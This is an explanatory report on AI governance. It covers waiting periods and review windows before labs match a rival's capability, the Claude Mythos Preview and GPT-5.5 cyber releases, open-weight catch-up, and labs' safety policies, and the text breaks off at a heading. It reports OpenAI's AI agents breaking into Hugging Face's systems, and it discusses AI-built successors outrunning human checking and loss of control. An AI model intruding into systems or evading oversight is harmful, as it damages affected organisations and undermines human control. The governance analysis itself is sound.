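# Waiting periods and review windows before AI developers match a rival's capability

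## What a waiting period is, and what starts it

In AI governance, a waiting period is a fixed time during which a rule or promise bars a specified use or release of an AI model. A review window is a period when someone outside the company that made the model may examine it, and the company may or may not be free to release it in the meantime. Interest in both grew in 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies began publicly calling for slower AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on competition between two AI firms.

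These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. When one of them makes an announcement (a public statement that its model has some capability, whether or not anyone outside can use the model), the others have to decide how soon to release something similar. Whoever releases first tends to win extra market share, known as the first-mover advantage, and a developer that holds back alone gives up that share. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no lab can slow down by itself under "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals. This is why a delay that binds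 more than one company is appealing.

### From a trained model to general release

Developers first pretrain a model in a long run on a very large body of data, then train it further to shape its behaviour, and then test it. Most large developers have published policies for the testing stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes what these policies share. They set capability thresholds, which are levels at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. They also include measures to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to prevent misuse, and they set conditions under which the developer would halt its deployment plans.

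Three kinds of use follow, and they can overlap with the testing. Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company that made it, including for research on later models. Limited release gives access to a chosen group of outsiders. General release opens the model to any customer or to the public. A developer can stop for a long time at any of these points, and it can make its announcement at any of them. For example, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its then-unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit old flaws in widely used software. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model and nobody can take it back. A delay therefore helps only if it comes before release, whereas developers of other models can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw access afterward.

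A rival's announcement puts pressure on each of these steps. Testing is perhaps the easiest to shorten, since every week cut from it brings the release a week closer. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic's safety staff warned in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei ordered almost a week of further tests while competitors hurried out their own models, a decision he called "painful". The model turned out weaker than feared. Safeguards can also be relaxed. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that some companies' policies let them lower their protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Developers may also shorten or skip the limited stage, and they have a reason to start using a new model for internal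 research earlier, since that may speed up work on its successor.

That last pressure has nothing to do with customers, so a rule about public release would not affect it. Musk made a related point in September 2026, when he said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer can therefore be barred from releasing a model but not from using it internally, or the reverse.

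### What starts the clock

The event that starts a waiting period or a review window is its trigger. Quite a lot depends on which event the rule-maker picks.

A waiting period could start for one developer when a rival announces a capability. The date is public, so nobody needs to look inside a company to know when the wait began. But somebody has to decide whether the second developer's model is similar enough for the rule to apply, and whether a blog post with a few test scores counts as an announcement or a working demonstration is required. This trigger also lets the announcing company choose the day its competitors must start waiting.

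The waiting period could instead start when a developer completes its own model, regardless of its rivals' progress. This rule would apply to leaders and followers alike. However, outsiders will often not know the completion date, and "complete" is hard to define when a company can keep adjusting a model for months after the main training run. An informal forum post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, avoids that difficulty by counting from a developer's own previous release. Each lab would leave a minimum gap between its frontier releases, meaning first public deployments of models above an agreed level of capability or computing power. Minor updates would not count. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks.

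The clock can also start when the developer gives the model to a reviewer, such as a government agency. The developer then chooses the date and has good reason to choose an early one. This trigger would be harder to apply with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who has continuing access to the developer's systems, much as an employee does, because there may be no particular day when the developer hands over the model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes an evaluator role that covers training pipelines and processes as well as finished models.

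The trigger determines when the period begins, but not what the developer may do during it. If the wait bars release, the developer must hold a finished product until the period ends. If the window only allows inspection, the reviewer may test the model and object to it, but the developer may still release it before the window closes. Such a window can still affect timing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should leave room for an entirely voluntary government review. Once a fixed wait ends, the developer can release the model whatever the tests found, unless someone has the power to extend the wait or block the model.

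### An example with dates

Suppose Lab A announces a new capability on 1 March. Lab B finishes training a similar model on 10 March and is ready to release it on 20 March.

| Rule | Clock starts | Clock ends | B's earliest general release | Days B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | 20 March | 0 |
| 30-day bar on release, from A's announcement | 1 March | 31 March | 31 March | 11 |
| 30-day bar on release, from B's submission to a reviewer | 20 March | 19 April | 19 April | 30 |
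| 30-day window for inspection only, from B's submission | 20 March | 19 April | 20 March | 0 |
| 14-day bar on internal research use, from the end of B's training | 10 March | 24 March | 20 March | 0 |

A thirty-day wait delays B by eleven days if it starts with A's announcement, and by thirty if it starts when the reviewer receives B's finished model. The first delay is shorter because B spends nineteen of those days finishing its model anyway. A slower developer, ready on 5 April, would lose no time, while one ready on 2 March would lose 29 days, so a rival-triggered wait delays the closest competitor most. Under the reviewer-triggered wait, B could bring its release forward to 9 April by handing the model over on 10 March, the day training ended, but the reviewer might then be examining a model with unfinished safeguards.

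The 14-day bar does not apply to public release, so from 20 to 24 March, B's customers, including Lab A if it bought access, could use the model for AI research while B's own researchers could not.

### What a delay is meant to prevent, and what it costs

Those who favour delays have four harms in mind.

- Safety tests cut short to keep up: a developer rushing to match a rival may release its model before it has finished looking for dangerous behaviour.
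- Software flaws attacked before anyone patches them: a model that finds flaws helps attackers and defenders alike, but defenders need longer to make use of what it finds.
- Imitation of a capability before anyone understands its safeguards: a second developer may reproduce an ability while the first is still learning how people misuse it.
- AI-assisted research that outruns human checking: a new model may help to build its successor before people have worked out whether the new model itself is safe.

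A delay works better against some of these than others, and the choice of trigger matters. In the case of shortened tests, suppose B could drop a week of testing and be ready on 13 March. With no rule, it gains a week in the market. Under a thirty-day wait from A's announcement, it gains nothing, because it releases on 31 March either way, so it may as well run the tests. Under a thirty-day wait from submission, B submits a week earlier and releases a week earlier, on 12 April, so it gains the same week as with no rule. The rival-triggered wait therefore looks better for discouraging shortened tests, at least for B. But Lab A faces no wait at all, and a rule that delays everyone except the first to announce gives each developer another reason to be first.

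With software flaws, it matters who has the model during the delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats release as a game in which the lab first chooses who gets access and when, and a defender and an attacker then compete. The defender has to build and test a patch, while the attacker only has to exploit the flaw, so equal gains in AI capability speed up the attacker more. The defender's protection depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, not on their absolute level. Withholding the model from everyone for a month therefore does little for defenders, but giving it only to them for that month could help a great deal. In the paper's simulations, early release to defenders is the lab's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases. Those percentages rest on estimates gathered with the help of language models, so they are less reliable than the reasoning about patches.

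Delay serves a different purpose in research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, because how people secure and monitor a system matters far more once it can build its own successor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the general worry mathematically. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (a flat-out race). A firm's capability is the integral of its past speeds, or their running total, and the frontier F is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. Once F rises above a safety threshold S, both firms face some chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. That chance never falls as the gap F − S grows, but each equal increase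 in the gap adds no more to it than the one before.

Because F is the higher of the two capabilities, holding back only the firm that is behind leaves the danger unchanged. If this picture is roughly right, a rival-triggered wait is a poor tool against runaway research. It could help if the leader chose to slow down because it was less afraid of being overtaken, but the rule would not require that. A wait that starts with each developer's own model would at least apply to the leader.

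The main drawback of any such delay is that useful systems arrive later. Amodei himself expects large gains from AI in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, and each month of waiting delays those gains by a month. The burden is also uneven if only some developers wait. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has said that its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models hurt its competitive position.

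### Which of these exist

No rule in force anywhere appears to make one developer wait when another announces a capability. The closest published design, which is still a proposal, is *Coordinated Pausing* by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It would have developers stop work on similar models after one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

One company, Anthropic, has voluntarily adopted a waiting period that starts when it trains its own model. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would not use any model that advances the frontier in research to improve later models for 14 days after training it. The promise does not cover public release. Amodei has recommended a longer wait required by law, but that is still only a proposal.

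A weak form of outside review also exists. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework that would give the US government up to 30 days with certain models before their developers release them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to license models or clear them in advance, so the government could only inspect them during that window. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a US agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but this is also still a proposal.

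## How rivals respond to an announced capability: Claude Mythos Preview and earlier cases

Developers decide how fast to follow a rival, because no rule stops them. The best-documented recent case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Sixteen days later, OpenAI publicly released a model that did about as well as Mythos Preview in one government test of hacking skill.

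### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The programs' maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

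Anthropic had no plans to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because attackers could use the same skills and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably catch the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to match the model soon, so it gave defenders access first. The launch partners in Project Glasswing were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Google trains its own frontier models, so at least one direct rival was using Mythos Preview with Anthropic's permission.

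The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. But this was a limited release, not strictly a waiting period, because Anthropic set no end date. Anthropic also held back its own model because of what that model could do, and no other developer had to wait.

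### OpenAI's releases over the next month

OpenAI made its first move a week later, when its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model, trained to refuse fewer security requests. Only vetted security firms, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI was also expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the first participating organisations.

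GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April. Paying ChatGPT users got it that day, and outside developers could build on it from 24 April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI rated its cyber skills "High" on its own risk scale, below "Critical", and added stricter filters that it admitted some users might find annoying.

On 30 April Altman promised a specialised version for "critical cyber defenders" within days, in a post that Neowin (2026) reproduced. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, explains how the three levels of access differ. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to produce a working attack on a published flaw. A vetted user gets the attack code and can try it on a test system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the attack against a live target, for customers with authority to test it. OpenAI expected this last version to be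 more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much more skilled.

| Date (2026) | Release | Who could use it | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | 0 |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders | 7 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Paying ChatGPT users | 16 |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | 30 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview, wider access | About 150 more organisations | 56 |
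| 16 July | Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI | The public, with open weights due by 27 July | 100 |

The companies set all these terms themselves. The US government's voluntary 30-day window, under Executive Order 14409, came only after the Mythos announcement.

OpenAI's reasons for choosing these dates are not fully clear. Willison (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026), Constellation Research acknowledged that the move could be attributed to "Anthropic envy", but saw a safer way of releasing dangerous models emerging. OpenAI said that it was preparing for stronger models of its own. Its vetting programme was two months old when Anthropic announced Glasswing, so OpenAI almost certainly did not borrow the whole idea. It also could not have built GPT-5.5 in 16 days, and nearly 200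 early-access partners had already given it feedback on the model. At most, Anthropic's announcement affected the timing and terms of GPT-5.5's release, and it may have affected neither.

A rival-triggered wait would have had a limited effect on these dates. A 30-day bar on release starting on 7 April would have ended on 7 May. GPT-5.5 would have come out 14 days later than it did, but GPT-5.5-Cyber would not have been delayed, and neither would Kimi K3, even if the rule had applied in China. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered GPT-5.4-Cyber, because it was an older model with fewer refusals and was available only to vetted users. Judging whether GPT-5.5 was similar enough to Mythos Preview would also have been hard, since most outsiders could not try Mythos Preview.

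### How close the match was

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran both companies' models through a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from surveying a small corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

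GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had solved before. Ten attempts are too few to show much about the size of Anthropic's lead. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance alone would produce a gap this large in Mythos's favour nearly one time in five.

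On this test, OpenAI had a model as good as the one Anthropic first announced, and made it generally available within 16 days of the announcement. The real lag between the two companies' work was longer, because Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The test's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so neither company's score shows that its model could break into a well-protected business.

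The companies also seem to have disagreed about how safe it was to sell such a model. On 22 May, in its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview. By then GPT-5.5 had been on general release for a month, with safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient. Either GPT-5.5 was not quite as capable as Mythos Preview, or one of the companies was wrong about the safeguards. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later admitted that the company had underestimated its models' cyber capabilities in the real world. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* added that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed this risk. A rule that relied on each developer to say whether its model matched a rival's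 would be open to the same kind of mistake.

### Earlier signs that rivals speed each other up

The Mythos case doesn't show whether Anthropic's announcement hurried OpenAI. There is better evidence that OpenAI reacted to Gemini 3, which Google released, and did not just announce, in November 2025. At the start of December, The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

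The memo is good evidence that competition from Google changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but weaker evidence that it changed the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. OpenAI had an interest in denying that it rushed, but a few weeks is too short to develop a frontier model from scratch.

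Press reports from earlier in 2025 bear more directly on safety. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both could be true, since automated tests are faster and a company in a hurry has more reason to build them. Two months earlier, Anthropic had spent an extra week testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows that a developer under the same pressure can also choose to test for longer.

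### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, Glasswing's partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

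Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and Mythos Preview estimated that they contained 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these, found that about 91 per cent were real, and confirmed 62 per cent as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws in those categories to the maintainers, who had patched 75. The share patched was smaller across all severities. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count on the same date: 1,596 flaws reported across 281 projects, and 97 patched to its knowledge.

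Anthropic explained that its disclosure policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and that many had so far had less than half that time. It added that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But maintainers were clearly short of time too, and a few asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Meanwhile, companies had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that any customer could use. They were mostly fixing their own code, which is quicker than reporting a flaw to a volunteer and waiting for a fix. For open-source software, better access to Mythos Preview may have mattered less than having enough people to make the repairs.

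Some outsiders doubted the whole account. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. AISI's results suggest that Mythos Preview was unusually good at carrying out an attack, but that is a different skill from finding new flaws in well-tested software. Anthropic's public record of disclosures did not help its case. Patrick Garrity (2026), who tracks vulnerabilities at the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update the record from 22 May until about the start of September.

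Even on Anthropic's own figures, a 30-day wait would have ended before maintainers had fixed most of the flaws they knew about. This is an argument against very short waits as a way to protect software, and for spending the waiting time on repairs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic promised to shift the programme's support towards repairs. The expansion added partners from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

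Restricting access puts defenders outside the chosen group at a disadvantage. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, found that its strict guardrails made it useless for the job, and turned to a Chinese one. Brockman has since advised companies to get approval for OpenAI's less restricted models before they need them, but an organisation that nobody has vetted may discover that need only in the middle of an attack. Anthropic's own vetting programme, which it expanded to three tiers on 6 October, lets security professionals apply to use its most capable models with weaker blocking.

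### The "defender's window"

Such programmes are meant to use the "defender's window", which OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* defines as the head start that defenders with frontier models have over attackers who rely on widely available open-weight ones. Defenders also have the advantage of being able to give an AI system direct access to their own code. OpenAI tried this itself in a security drive with more than 250 staff, and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

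The window opens when defenders get a capable model and closes when attackers can run an equally capable one without anyone's permission. Its length therefore depends on how quickly open-weight developers catch up. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, who heads OpenAI's global affairs work, applied the idea to politics and argued that lawmakers also have only a short time to set rules.

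The definition assumes that safeguards stop attackers from getting much help from closed models on general release. If that is wrong, the window for flaws that GPT-5.5 can find began to close on 23 April. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to automate their security with its products. Its open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks frontier developers for model access, funding, training and help with fixes, but not for a delay to any release.

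### How long followers take

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reported. Counting from 7 April, a lag of four to seven months would have given Glasswing's partners until some time between August and November 2026.

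Those few months can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could reliably complete tasks roughly a third to a half as long. These fractions are rough because AISI based its estimate on few long tasks, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the trend predicted.

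Test results for Kimi K3 suggest that open-weight developers had not caught up by July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model jointly with AISI, and CAISI (2026) reported that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. An attacker would thus have had a weaker tool than Mythos Preview. But Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks.

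For AI abilities overall, the research group Epoch AI has found that Chinese models trail the US frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. In June, Anthropic similarly forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The closest competitor can be much faster, as OpenAI was. A wait of a few weeks might therefore decide which of two leading US companies sells first, but it is short compared with the time most other developers need to catch up.

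### Would US delays let Chinese developers catch up?

A ChinaTalk analysis disputes the argument, often made by opponents of delay, that if US companies wait, Chinese ones will carry on and overtake them. Its starting point is that Chinese developers benefit from following close behind, which it calls "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind someone else. One form is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, copy techniques that others have already proved, or steal secrets.

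ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The larger figure draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. IFP estimates from distillation experiments that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole cuts it by a little more.

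If US developers held each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from during that time. ChinaTalk reasons that the Chinese developers would lose roughly six months too, so the balance between the two countries might not change much. The US companies' lead might even grow if their unreleased models are counted.

How well this works depends on how much the delay also slows Chinese developers. Suppose that US developers currently release each model as soon as they finish it, that Chinese developers are seven months behind, and that US research continues at full speed during the hold. Let *d* be the share of the six-month delay that also affects Chinese developers. The gap between the best models each side has built is then 7 + 6*d* months, and the gap between the models customers can use is 1 + 6*d* months.

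| Share of the delay that China also loses (*d*) | Gap in best models built | Gap in models on release |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 7 months | 1 month |
| Half (0.5) | 10 months | 4 months |
| All (1) | 13 months | 7 months |

ChinaTalk's example corresponds to the bottom row, where the 13 months is close to its estimate for China without any help. Even in the top row, US developers keep their seven-month lead in what they have built, but they could lose most of their lead in the market. If that reduced their revenue enough to slow their research, the seven-month lead would shrink too. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

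There are good reasons to think *d* is less than one. Chinese developers could keep learning from US models that are already out. A delay also would not stop theft, chip smuggling or researchers talking to each other, and a limited release might leak. The 6.5-month estimate for distillation also rests on little evidence. It fits the observed gap, since 13 months minus 6.5 is close to seven, but so would any other advantage worth about six months, such as more efficient use of computing power. ChinaTalk rejects that explanation because developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find more efficient methods sooner.

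Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences against distillation have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers now recover a model's hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. If these defences hold up, Chinese developers will learn less from a public release, so delaying it would deprive them of less. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences. Such defences also work less well for coding, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. Coding is the skill behind most cyberattacks and, according to ChinaTalk, the area in which Chinese developers are closest to the US.

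The delay ChinaTalk discusses would apply to all leading US developers. A wait triggered by a rival's announcement would usually do much less to hold China back, because the first company's model would already be out and anyone could learn from it. Mythos Preview was an exception because Anthropic limited it to chosen partners. GPT-5.5 was the first model matching Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" that Chinese developers could openly buy access to through resellers. A 30-day wait from Anthropic's announcement would have delayed that access by 14 days.

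## What developers' own safety policies say about a rival's release

Both companies in the Mythos case have published safety policies covering what they may do when a competitor catches up or neglects safety. The policies are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. OpenAI's policy lets it loosen its safeguards in response to a careless rival. Under Anthropic's policy, a rival's progress can end a promised delay, but in one situation Anthropic would have to wait if its rivals had good safety measures. Neither policy sets a fixed waiting period that starts with a rival's announcement.

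### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model opens up a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

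An exception headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another developer develops or releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that the rival has already raised the risk, and OpenAI's own precautions can now do less to reduce it, because an attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can use the rival's system instead.

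OpenAI promises four checks before it uses the exception:

- It will rigorously confirm that a rival has done this.
- It will assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk of severe harm, and go ahead only if it does not.
- It will publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It will keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim.

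OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system. The framework's wording is broader and could also cover a model that a rival has built but not released.

The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Her paraphrase leaves out the rule's checks, though it is unclear how much protection they give.

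The promise to stay more protective than the rival stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it also lets the least careful developer determine how far OpenAI may loosen its safeguards. If OpenAI judged Kimi K3's hacking skills to be High, for example, it could stay more protective with very few safeguards, because Kimi K3 does not block requests to develop cyberattacks. The main remaining check would be the assessment of overall risk, which OpenAI carries out itself. Such an assessment can miss the combined effect of several companies' decisions. Suppose three companies each conclude, correctly, that loosening their own safeguards adds little to the danger from one careless model. If all three go ahead, attackers have four weakly protected models to try instead of one.

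A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when the company does not use the exception. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own senior staff, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and any public evidence of how those companies protect them, when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require the four checks for this ordinary judgement. One outside assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

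### The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026

The competitor clause seems to have remained in place after the Hugging Face incident. On 18 August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios called this a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI described were about its own research: stricter isolation of the computers on which models run code, more monitoring, and stronger evidence during training that models behave as intended. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause.

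In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and the document still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised text since then, so the 2025 clause is probably still in force. It covers Critical models as well as High ones.

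OpenAI also slowed down in August for reasons that didn't involve a rival. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, because of the break-in and early evidence about its own model Astra.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

The main promise in Anthropic's safety policy used to make no allowance for competitors. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 14 May 2025, described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said Anthropic would have to pause training temporarily if its models' growth outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

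Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment. Anthropic now lists precautions it plans to take whatever other developers do. It also recommends a more demanding set for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Its remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. The table follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026.

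| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
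| A rival adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival has such a model, or soon will, but has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last situation, in which a careless rival is close behind, follows from the conditions on the first two promises, although the appendix does not list it. OpenAI wrote its clause for this situation. If a rival is close behind, Anthropic is no longer clearly in the lead, and if that rival is careless, not all competitors have strong safety measures. One such rival is enough to remove both promises, even if every other developer is careful.

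The promise to match careful rivals is the closest either policy comes to a wait triggered by a rival. It could delay a finished model because of what other companies had done. But the delay would start when Anthropic had strong evidence of its rivals' safety measures, possibly long after they announced a model, and would last until Anthropic decided it had caught up. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

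"Highly capable" also sets a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Under the current wording, Mythos Preview's hacking skills alone would not have required Anthropic to hold it back, and GPT-5.5's release would not have changed Anthropic's obligations. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice, which its policy allows. Version 3.1, which took effect five days before the Mythos announcement, clarified that the company could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

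Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. When Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report, and Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The Trust can also require outside reviews of risk reports. OpenAI's exception does not require board approval, although a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

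### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics' answer

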